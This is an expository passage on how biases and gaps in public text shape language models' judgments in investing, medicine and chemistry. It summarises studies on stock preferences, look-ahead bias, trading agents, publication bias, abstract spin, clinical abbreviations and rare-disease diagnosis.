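Even among large American companies, some get far more attention than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for an effect of this on investment decisions. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. For each one, another model wrote equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and for selling. Each argument predicted a price change of exactly 5%. With the evidence balanced, any steady choice should come from what the model already believed. Six models made each decision ten times, with the arguments in random order, and the researchers calculated

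preference score = |times the model chose buy − times it chose sell| / 10

The table shows the average score for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value.

| Model | Largest quarter | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

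The vertical bars in the formula mean an absolute value, which removes the sign, so the score measures how consistently a model chooses, whichever option it favours. A model that chose "sell" nine times out of ten would score 0.8, the same as one that chose "buy" nine times. Lee and colleagues describe the pattern as a preference for large companies, and suggest that models form stronger views about companies they have read more about. But DeepSeek-V3's fall from 0.86 to 0.67 doesn't show that it favoured buying the larger companies. A model choosing at random would score about 0.25 on average, because ten coin tosses usually don't split evenly, so GPT-4.1's scores are closer to chance than they look. Even the smallest quarter consists of S&P 500 companies, so the test provides little evidence about obscure companies.

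On investment style, the study found that all six models sided more often with arguments that a recent trend would reverse than with arguments that it would continue, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance. The models almost always changed a decision when all the arguments opposed it, but much less often when most opposed it and some supported it. Lee and colleagues note that this may not apply to reasoning models, which can add up the predicted price changes.

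A follow-up, *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar test on five models whose weights are public, using a score that, unlike the earlier one, separates buying from selling. It runs from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Llama 4 Scout scored +0.62, meaning it chose to buy about 81% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored +0.58 and a small DeepSeek model +0.10, while Gemma 4 and Mistral-24B were close to zero. Llama 4 Scout was also in the earlier study, so its consistent choices there were probably mostly decisions to buy. Mistral-24B was in both studies too, and its results show that a model can favour buying some companies and selling others in a way that cancels out overall. These overall scores don't show whether a model is more likely to buy large companies than small ones.

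Park and colleagues also adjusted the lean from inside the model. A neural network computes many thousands of internal values, often called neurons. In each model they found one neuron that strongly affected the choice between buying and selling, and they added a fixed amount to its value whenever the model ran. Larger additions moved the score steadily in one direction. Bringing the score to about zero changed 30% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 33% of Llama 4 Scout's, but changed results on seven general and financial tests by at most 1.6 percentage points.

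The adjustment affected research as well as decisions. Park and colleagues had Qwen3-8B investigate companies by searching their earnings call transcripts. After they reduced its lean towards buying, 88% more of its search queries were for bad news, and it opened more negative passages. An investor who gives a model access to documents therefore can't assume it will search them even-handedly. The adjustment works only on models whose internal values the user can change. A score of zero also isn't necessarily right, because some lean towards buying may be justified if most shares rise over the period that matters to an investor.

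### Reading too much into recent returns

Models that favour reversal when they read arguments may expect trends to continue when they read numbers. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B twelve months of a share's returns, without the company's name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. The forecast was about 0.39 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point the share had gained in the latest month. Higher returns in earlier months also raised the forecast, but by less. Human forecasters make the same mistake, known as extrapolation.

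Real share prices don't have a perfect forecast to compare against, so Gao and colleagues also used artificial series, in which each number is

next value = ρ × current value + random noise

When ρ is 0, the latest number contains no information about the next one, so a good forecaster ignores it. When ρ is 1, the latest number is the best forecast. The researchers tested whether the model's forecasts tended to be too high after it raised them, using a measure that is zero for an ideal forecaster and negative for one that overreacts. The model scored −0.46 when ρ was 0 and −0.26 when ρ was 1, so it overreacted most when the numbers were pure noise, as people do.

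Earlier research had found that telling a model to be rational made little difference. Gao and colleagues instead trained the model further on examples that paired a series with a better forecast, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which cost a few hundred dollars. For the artificial series, the overreaction shrank and was no longer statistically significant. For shares, they trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The effect of the latest month's return on its forecast went from +0.39 to −0.12, in line with a tendency for shares that have recently done well to fall back slightly.

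Gao and colleagues attribute the original bias to financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, which often assume that trends will continue, and suggest that human raters may have reinforced it in post-training. They did not test this by changing the training text. In the case of the Chinese companies, ChatGPT's foreign bias disappeared when someone supplied the missing facts. Here the model already had the relevant numbers but used them badly, so the remedy was more training. Neither remedy necessarily makes money. Other traders can also act on the tendency of recent winners to fall back, because it is public knowledge.

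### Why tests on the past flatter a model

Trading methods are usually checked with a backtest, which applies the method to past data and calculates what it would have earned. Backtesting a language model risks look-ahead bias, which occurs when the model's training text already describes the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Suppose someone asks a current model whether to buy airline shares in January 2020 and supplies only the news available then. The model's training text describes the pandemic that grounded most flights a few weeks later. The model might recommend selling and give a plausible reason, such as high fuel costs, but the recommendation would be based on information that an analyst in January 2020 would not have had.

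A little of this can make a mediocre forecaster look brilliant. If a model remembers the outcome in some of the test cases and has to forecast the rest,

measured accuracy = share remembered + (1 − share remembered) × true accuracy

If a model can predict whether a share will rise or fall with 52% accuracy, and also remembers the outcome in a fifth of the test cases, it will score about 62%. Its accuracy on next year's prices will still be 52%, because it has no outcomes to remember.

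Restricting the test to dates after a model's stated training cut-off helps, but Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, warn that models sometimes know about events after that date. Retrieved documents can also leak later information, because websites edit old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank pages partly by how important they later turned out to be. Of 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and 1.2% discussed survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the stock market. Lee and colleagues' 427 companies, for example, are all survivors, which matters little for measuring a model's preferences but would distort any estimate of profits.

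The studies above handle this problem differently. Gao and colleagues hid names and dates, which makes it hard for the model to recognise a share. Cao and colleagues relied on the developers' stated training cut-offs, so any news from late 2024 in DeepSeek's training data would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

### Trading at live prices

The surest protection is to have the model trade before anyone knows the outcome. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave several models $10,000 each in simulated money and let them trade American shares and funds hourly from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. GPT-5 lost 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 4.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which scored lower on general tests, gained 14.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Claude repeated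 the consensus in their training data, which share prices already reflected.

That explanation fits the idea that public knowledge is worth little in a market, but seven weeks is too short to test it. A portfolio whose returns typically differ from the index by 20 percentage points over a year will typically differ by about 7 points over seven weeks through chance alone. DeepSeek-V3 finished 10 points ahead, which is unremarkable for the best of several contestants. It presumably learned from much the same kinds of public text as the others, so a shared consensus can't easily explain why it did so much better.

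A much larger record comes from DX Research Group, which runs platforms where people set up AI trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrency and related contracts, and reports no sign that either group could predict prices. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026, paying a fee of 2.3% on every trade, and 16% of the accounts made a profit. The second group traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August. In the last four days measured, its agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. Only 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of the people.

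The group had little reason to exaggerate its own product's losses. Fees don't explain them, because the second group would have lost about $148,000 even without fees. But the human traders came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent good traders. The results also depend heavily on the software around the model. Users chose a risk setting that largely determined how much the agents borrowed, and agents were much more likely to trade whatever appeared on a short list of top movers. The median agent borrowed the same amount relative to its stake in calm and volatile markets. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, agents calculated how far the price could move before they lost their stake, but this didn't change the size of their positions.

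The first group also shows why a widely available model may have trouble beating a market. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, although owners could adjust their agents' settings and instructions. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. When so many buyers reach the same conclusion at once, their purchases drive up the price, much as McLean and Pontiff believe happens when investors read the same paper.

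Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the best result among these tests in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%, though the account also had a larger fall from its peak. Their system includes language models that analyse news and the economy, but the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead, so the live result provides little evidence about the models' judgment. The researchers tested versions that used the language models only afterwards, by replaying the same period.

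### What a private archive can add

None of these tests gave a model an investment firm's own knowledge. The best-known attempt to train a model on private financial text is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained in 2023 on general text and its own archive of financial documents. It did better than open models of similar size on financial language tasks. But GPT-4, a general-purpose model, soon outscored it on several public tests, including one with questions about the figures in company reports.

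This history shows that general ability can make up for a lack of specialist text when the task is to read a document. The answer in such tests is usually in the document, so an archive of other documents gives little advantage. These tests do not measure the value of knowing something that other investors don't. An archive of news and company filings also differs from a record of what skilled investors decided and why. Bridgewater's smaller model, which beat general models at picking out relevant information, had learned from the firm's experts as well as its data.

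Jiang and colleagues collected 201,247 decisions by 151 fund managers and well-known commentators, along with the events and reasoning behind them, and asked leading models to write investment arguments in the same style. Another language model judged these arguments and gave them only 1.8 out of 5 for reasoning. The researchers took the investors' reasoning from sources such as video commentary and fund reports, or inferred it from their trades. A fund manager who explains a purchase on video has usually already bought and may gain if viewers buy too, so even a very large collection like this is likely to leave out the ideas that investors are still using.

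## Medicine: trial reports, clinical notes and hospital records

Unlike traders, drug companies have an incentive to publish their successes rather than their failures, because published successes help to sell drugs. Medicine is also one of the few fields where outsiders can count the missing reports. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the FDA sees the plan for each trial before it begins. Researchers can therefore compare a complete list of these trials with what journals published.

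### Trials that never reached a journal

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal reports of those trials. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested the drug had worked, and 3 were published as negative. Someone who read every published report would have counted 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94%, while the FDA's figure for all 74 was 51%.

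If the journals had described each trial as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and presenting failures as successes raised it from 73% to 94%. The formula in the first section covers only the effect of the unpublished trials.

In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores.

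| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA reviewed | 74 | 30 |
| Share the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The update counts the older negative trials slightly differently, with 4 of 37 reported as negative.) Six of the newer negative trials never appeared. Two more appeared only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit but did not handle dropouts as originally planned. Turner and colleagues think rules requiring companies to register trials in advance probably explain much of the improvement. When they restricted the analysis to doses the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared, with both sources giving 0.33. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so this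 restriction also excludes many disappointing results.

People who read only abstracts get an even more favourable picture. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* tracks 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 older ones, through each stage of reporting. Journals published 77 of them. Ten negative trials appeared positive because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one, and the abstracts of five more presented the treatment as effective. Only 10 of the 77 published trials had a clearly negative abstract, although the FDA had found 52 of the 105 negative or questionable.

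The FDA posts its reviews online, so these trials are in public text even though they are missing from the journals. A model may have trained on both the reviews and the journal articles, and an experiment could show which of them its answers match.

### Judging treatments that do not work

Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, tested Claude Sonnet on 140 questions about whether treatments work. The questions were based on Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials. The reviews had found a benefit for half of the questions and no effect for the other half. Claude answered with and without abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Sun and Guo also built an agent that searches PubMed repeatedly and updates its conclusion after each search.

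| System | Correct when the treatment works | Correct when it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet alone | 91.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet with ten PubMed abstracts | 95.7% | 31.4% |
| Agent, up to 20 searches | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Agent that stops once its conclusion settles | 77.1% | 61.4% |

Claude Sonnet misjudged most of the ineffective treatments, and the abstracts made its judgments worse. The agent also did worse on ineffective treatments when it searched more. It reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 7.9% of all questions with a limit of 3 searches, and on 15.7% with a limit of 20.

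Sun and Guo explain this with a simple model. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but each paper about it has a probability of ½ + b of reporting a benefit, and a program goes with the majority of the papers it has read. After t papers,

P(wrong answer) ≈ Φ(b√t / σ), where σ² = (½ + b)(½ − b)

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. If 60% of papers report a benefit, b is 0.1. The program is then wrong about 68% of the time after 5 papers, 82% after 20 and 98% after 100.

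The model requires more than half of the papers on a useless treatment to be positive. Leaving negative trials unpublished would rarely produce that majority on its own. By the usual standard of significance, a useless drug appears better than a placebo in about one trial in 40. If journals published all of those trials and 39% of the rest, which is the share of negative antidepressant trials they published, only about 6% of the published trials would be positive. But misleading reports could produce a positive majority, since 11 of the 14 negative antidepressant trials that reached a journal looked positive in print.

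The experiment doesn't prove that publication bias caused the errors. A model that tends to answer yes when asked whether a treatment works would give similar results even if the literature were unbiased. The balance between the two kinds of error also depends heavily on how a system reaches its answer. Sun and Guo tested another program that searched only once and reported a benefit only if several papers agreed. It was right on 98.6% of the ineffective treatments and 15.7% of the effective ones. The abstracts changed Claude Sonnet's score on ineffective treatments by only 8 questions out of 70.

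*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests a better test comparing several branches of medicine. Researchers would use trial registries to measure how much the journals in each branch overstate success, then check whether models make larger errors in the branches with more overstatement. A general tendency of models to say yes should affect all branches about equally.

### When the abstract oversells the result

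*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47–71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. An abstract with spin might leave out the main result, dwell on a subgroup of patients who improved, or claim more than the statistics support. Spin matters for models because they learn from abstracts in training and people also give them abstracts to summarise.

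In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how spin affects a model's reading of an abstract. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials from an earlier study of human readers. None of the trials had found a significant effect on its main outcome, but all the abstracts overstated the benefit. The earlier researchers had written a neutral version of similar length for each abstract and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A". One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results "slightly favoring" it, while the neutral version concluded that treatment A was not more effective.

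Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely it was that the treatment would benefit patients. For each model they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ × spin

where spin is 1 for an original abstract and 0 for a neutral one. β₀ is the model's average score for neutral abstracts, and β₁ is the number of points that spin adds. With only one yes-or-no variable, β₁ is just the difference between the two averages. For the doctors and cancer researchers in the earlier study it was 0.71. It was higher for every one of the 22 models, and averaged 3.38.

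Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the neutral versions sometimes contain different facts. In one pair, the original reports a significant improvement in detecting precancerous cells among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the neutral version gives the figures for all the women in the trial, which show no significant difference. But the human experts read the same abstracts, and their scores changed much less.

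When Yun and colleagues asked models directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. The average across models was 67%, where guessing would score 50%. Even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were swayed by spin more than the experts were, so failing to notice it was only part of the problem. As with the laboratory decisions in LabBench, the models did not apply relevant knowledge until a prompt pointed to it.

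Spin also carried over into summaries for the public. Each model rewrote all the abstracts in language suitable for a ten-year-old, and three of the models that were good at detecting spin then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They scored summaries of the original abstracts higher, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. These differences depended much more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them. No patients or other lay readers took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

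### Prompts that reduce the effect of spin

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. Telling the models whether each abstract contained spin reduced the average effect from 3.38 points to 1.94. Giving each model its own earlier verdict, which was sometimes wrong, reduced it to 2.59. The effect fell most, to 1.14, when the model decided whether the abstract contained spin and then rated the treatment in the same answer.

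All three prompts also told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, so part of the improvement may come from models marking down anything they had labelled as spin rather than reading the results better. In one example, GPT-4o Mini's score for the original abstract fell from 7 to 4 with the best prompt, while its score for the neutral version fell from 3 to 2.

A second experiment used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The effect of spin was smaller, at 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference, and the combined prompt helped less than it had with the cancer trials. Yun and colleagues think the effect was smaller because a model did the rewriting. The cancer abstracts may also have contained unusually strong spin.

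Models do much better with a narrower question. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary end point, the main outcome chosen in advance. It was right for 97% of the trials when given the title and abstract, and for 92% when given only the conclusions. It classified ten failed trials as successful from their conclusions but not from their full abstracts. Six of those conclusions did not mention the primary end point, so a human reader could easily have made the same mistake.

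Koechli and colleagues took all their trials from leading journals and did not select them for spin, so their sample was probably easier. The questions also differ, since whether a trial met its end point is a fact and whether a treatment would benefit patients is a judgment. Anyone using a model to read trials could still first ask whether the trial met its end point, and ask for the numbers behind the answer.

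A model cannot detect a switched outcome from the published article alone, however it is prompted, because it also needs the original plan. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on this comparison, giving them pairs of planned and reported outcomes such as "pain severity and knee range of motion" and "pain". A majority vote of three models correctly classified 90% of 2,496 pairs as matching or not. Always answering "no match" would have scored about 79%. Older models trained specifically for the task do better, but they need thousands of labelled examples.

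### The language of hospital notes

Trial reports are public even when they mislead, but most of what doctors write at work is private. Hospital notes are full of shorthand, which a model has to know before it can use the rest of a note. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured how much of this shorthand appears in public corpora and how much models understand.

The researchers chose 100 abbreviations from the discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of one hospital's records. They then searched three corpora for documents that contained both the abbreviation and its meaning. Because "CA" can stand for cancer or California, they had GPT-4o check whether the abbreviation had the intended meaning in up to 500 of the documents for each term, and scaled the count accordingly. They also estimated how many documents use each abbreviation without explaining it,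 and kept the larger of the two estimates. The table gives examples for Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models.

| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in the hospital's notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |
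| GBM | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

"AVSS" means that a patient has no fever and a normal pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Doctors write it constantly, and hardly anyone else has a reason to. Researchers and patients write a great deal about glioblastoma, a brain cancer. How often a term appears in the corpus gives almost no indication of how often doctors in that hospital use it. Across all 100 terms, the correlation between the two counts was 0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

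Jia and colleagues then asked models what each abbreviation meant, with only enough context to make the question clear.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Flan T5 11B | 38% |
| Alpaca 7B | 50% |
| OLMo 7B | 54% |
| LLaMA 7B | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | 55% |
| LLaMA 33B | 66% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

On a separate set of medical abbreviations, the models did better with those that appeared more often in their training text, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. Larger models also needed fewer examples. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the correct meaning of "AVSS".

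Claude's score is the study's best evidence that a model can understand hospital records without training on them. Anthropic has not said that it trained Claude on any. Claude may have learned the terms from a few web pages, licensed medical books or a private dataset, and the test can't distinguish between these. It may also have worked some of them out from context.

The test covers only vocabulary, and only from one hospital's intensive care patients. Understanding "AVSS" is much easier than knowing when doctors write it out of habit without looking closely at the patient, which a colleague on the ward might know. Models also need to handle shorthand that differs between hospitals and countries.

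### What training on hospital notes adds

Jia and colleagues also tested seven models that other groups had adapted for medicine through further training. One of them, MeLLaMA, was trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV and an earlier version of the same database.

| Medical model | Built on | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA 13B | Llama 2 | 61% | 84% |
| Meditron 8B | Llama 2 | 49% | 62% |
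| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 | 73% | 81% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 | 73% | 80% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Alpaca | 50% | 52% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 | 64% | 64% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 | 83% | 80% |

MeLLaMA gained the most by far, 23 points, and did about as well as a newer general model more than five times its size. It did particularly well on terms that are common in notes and rare online. But the test questions came from the same collection of notes it had trained on, so the gain probably overstates how much it would help with another hospital's records.

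The two OpenBioLLM models, which started from the newer Llama 3, gained nothing. Medical training may add less to newer models because they have already learned more of the vocabulary. The evidence for this is weaker for hospital records than for medical literature, because the table includes no newer base model further trained on hospital notes. The difference in how often "refused" appears in notes about Black and White patients suggests that hospital notes have their own bias, so training on them would not remove every bias.

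### Disputed claims and leading questions

Disputed medical claims are plentiful online, unlike hospital shorthand. Jia and colleagues examined 12 of them, including the claims that vaccines cause autism and that magnets relieve arthritis. For each one they estimated how many documents in the three corpora supported it and how many rejected it.

In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but these made up 31% of the documents that took a side. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66%. The share of supporting documents predicted the models' answers better than their number did. Across the corpora, the two claims with the highest shares were that magnet therapy works for arthritis and that fluoride in drinking water increases the risk of cancer. None of the three models with public training data denied either claim. Experts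 may see no need to write about a claim that few people take seriously, leaving mostly its supporters to write about it.

Most of the supporting documents came from personal blogs, news articles and companies selling health products, and very few came from research papers or forums for doctors. Quality filters do not reliably remove documents from these common sources, since the share of personal blogs rises under the DCLM filter.

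The wording of the question also made a large difference. Four general models answered two versions of a question about each claim. The direct version asked whether there was any evidence for it, and the other presupposed that it was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" (Chelation removes metals from the body and is not a cancer treatment.)

| Response from the four general models | Direct question | Question that presupposes the claim |
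|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 85% | 54% |
| Neutral | 4% | 13% |
| Supported the claim | 10% | 31% |

When asked directly about chelation, all four general models answered that there was no reliable evidence that it worked. When the question assumed that it worked, Flan T5 agreed, while Alpaca and Llama 3.1 hinted at possible benefits before mentioning the lack of evidence. Medical training did not solve the problem, as the medically adapted models supported 17% of claims when asked directly and 27% when the question assumed the claim was true. Each percentage for the general models is based on only 48 answers, from four models on 12 claims.

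These models evidently had the correct information, since they answered the direct question correctly. Their errors came from accepting the false premise, possibly because web pages use the same premise or because post-training rewards helpful answers. A doctor would do well to ask a model whether a drug causes a certain side effect before asking why.

Jia and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both used models that are now several generations old, the best of which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their results are good evidence of how gaps in text can affect a model, but not of the error rates of the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well do better on shorthand, where scores rose steeply between generations. Their performance on spin is harder to predict, because the older models that could detect spin were still swayed by it.

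### Rare diseases

Rare diseases seldom appear in text, so they can help test whether models fail because they were trained on too little text about a subject. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models lists of patients' symptoms and other findings and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. They sampled 2,000 cases with confirmed diagnoses from a collection of real patient records and grouped the diseases by how common they are.

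For diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000, eight small open models put the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases. For rarer diseases, none exceeded 4.6%. Averaging by disease instead of by patient makes the drop smaller, but it remains at least twofold. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 18.6% on the rarest group, and 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. The best of five medical models reached 7.6%.

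The small models' stated confidence was far too high for the rarest diseases, but better confidence estimates could not have made their answers reliable. If a model is right in 4.6% of cases and a doctor accepts only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be correct. Even a perfect measure of confidence could not exceed that limit, because the accepted answers would already include every correct one.

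The low scores have at least three possible causes: the models never learned about these diseases, they learned about them but failed to use the information, or the symptoms aren't enough to identify the disease. Jiang and colleagues tried to isolate the first cause by comparing common and rare diseases that appear about equally often in text. The gap in accuracy remained, which suggests that something other than exposure matters, but they found too few matching pairs to rule exposure out.

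Their other results help a little. If the models had the relevant knowledge and merely failed to use it, we might expect longer reasoning to help a lot. But on the 849 cases that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered both with and without reasoning, it gained only 1.9 percentage points from reasoning. The third cause certainly contributes. Even with a stored profile of every disease, 8,553 in all, a simple program that compared these profiles with each patient's findings put the right disease first in only 25.6% of the rarest cases, which was not reliably better than the largest models.

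A more direct test would give a model the profiles of the most likely diseases, including the correct one, and ask it to choose again. If this corrected an error, that would suggest the model had lacked or forgotten the relevant knowledge. The remaining errors would mean either that the model could not use the evidence or that the findings fitted several diseases equally well. When several diseases fit, a doctor might examine the patient again or order a genetic test to get information that reading can't provide.

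### Tests in working clinics

Jia and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Two studies from Kenya are exceptions. Both took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

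*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, examines GPT-4o's advice to clinical officers in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which the officers had asked the model for comments on their notes. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, and only seven responses failed to suit the patient's circumstances or the resources available. Models learn mostly from text produced in rich countries, so this is good evidence that public text can contain enough about medicine for a model to give suitable advice in a place that the text covers thinly.

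Local knowledge would have prevented some of the mistakes. GPT-4o read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air contains less oxygen. But the reviewers found invented or inaccurate content of any kind in only 3.4% of responses.

Potentially harmful advice was more common, at 7.8%, and usually involved the wrong medicine or a diagnosis the model had failed to consider. Clinical officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of the 115 cases, though follow-up found no patients harmed. In 118 other consultations, the model's advice led them to correct a risk in their original notes.

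The same group then ran a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a language model that automatically checked their notes, and 51 to work without it.

Officers wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans with the model's help. When experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, the odds that they approved were about 1.7 times as high with the model, both for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically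 significant. The model's likely effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

One reason may be that the officers often did not act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious type of alert, and judged 92% of its responses safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts judged the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%.

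Another reason is that few treatments failed in either group, so even excellent advice could have prevented only a few failures. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they are rarer still. Calculations made after the trial suggest that detecting a modest effect on them would require more than 100,000 patients.

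## Engineering: published successes, private designs and failed attempts

Most engineering firms never have to disclose the designs they tried and abandoned, whereas drug companies have to show a regulator the results of their trials. Much of what engineers rely on also stays inside the company. A foundry's process settings might include how slowly to cool a casting so that it doesn't crack. Engineers record in test logs which prototypes broke and under what load. A buyer may know that one supplier's bearings wear out early, but the company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing that.

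Accident investigators publish long reports when a bridge collapses, but a part that cracks on a test bench usually leads only to an internal memo. A model's training text therefore probably contains more about disasters than about the ordinary faults that engineers spend much of their time preventing.

Engineering standards specify things like the dimensions of a bolt. They are meant for wide use, but bodies such as ISO sell most of them. A model may still have learned much of their content, because textbooks, lecture notes and manufacturers' catalogues repeat it, though these versions can be incomplete or follow an older edition. An engineer who needs an exact limit should take it from the standard, and can check a model by asking it for a few values that changed in the latest edition.

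Chemistry has some of the best measurements of how such gaps affect a model. Chemists can run the experiments that nobody published and compare the results with the published ones.

### The ingredients that chemists choose

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that form when chemists heat a metal oxide in water with an amine, an organic molecule containing nitrogen. Different amines give different crystals, so chemists looking for new materials have good reason to try many. Journals require authors to deposit their crystal structures in a shared database, so the researchers could count the amines people had used. The database held 5,010 structures made with 415 amines, and 70 of those amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

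A popular choice can be a good one. Jia and colleagues note that 36% of entries in the main database of protein structures report using a polymer called PEG to grow the crystals. PEG's true success rate is higher, at 59%, so chemists arguably use it too little.

To test whether the popular amines worked better, the researchers chose 27 of them and 28 that were rare in the database or missing from it. All 55 were easy to buy, and the two groups cost about the same. The researchers planned ten experiments with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within a sensible range around the published recipe, and carried out 548 in all. Of the popular amines, 63% produced a good crystal in at least one experiment, compared with 75% of the others. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, so the experiments gave no sign that the popular amines worked better.

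The group's own laboratory notebooks had a similar skew. Over three years, three students had made 557 attempts to produce one family of crystals, and the notebooks included the failures. The students had run almost all the attempts at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. The random experiments succeeded across a wide range of pH, and more often at higher values.

This problem is different from publication bias. It can affect even a notebook that records every attempt, because how often chemists try something may have little to do with how well it works. Publishing all the failures would not reveal what happens at a pH that nobody tries.

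### Learning from habits and learning from random trials

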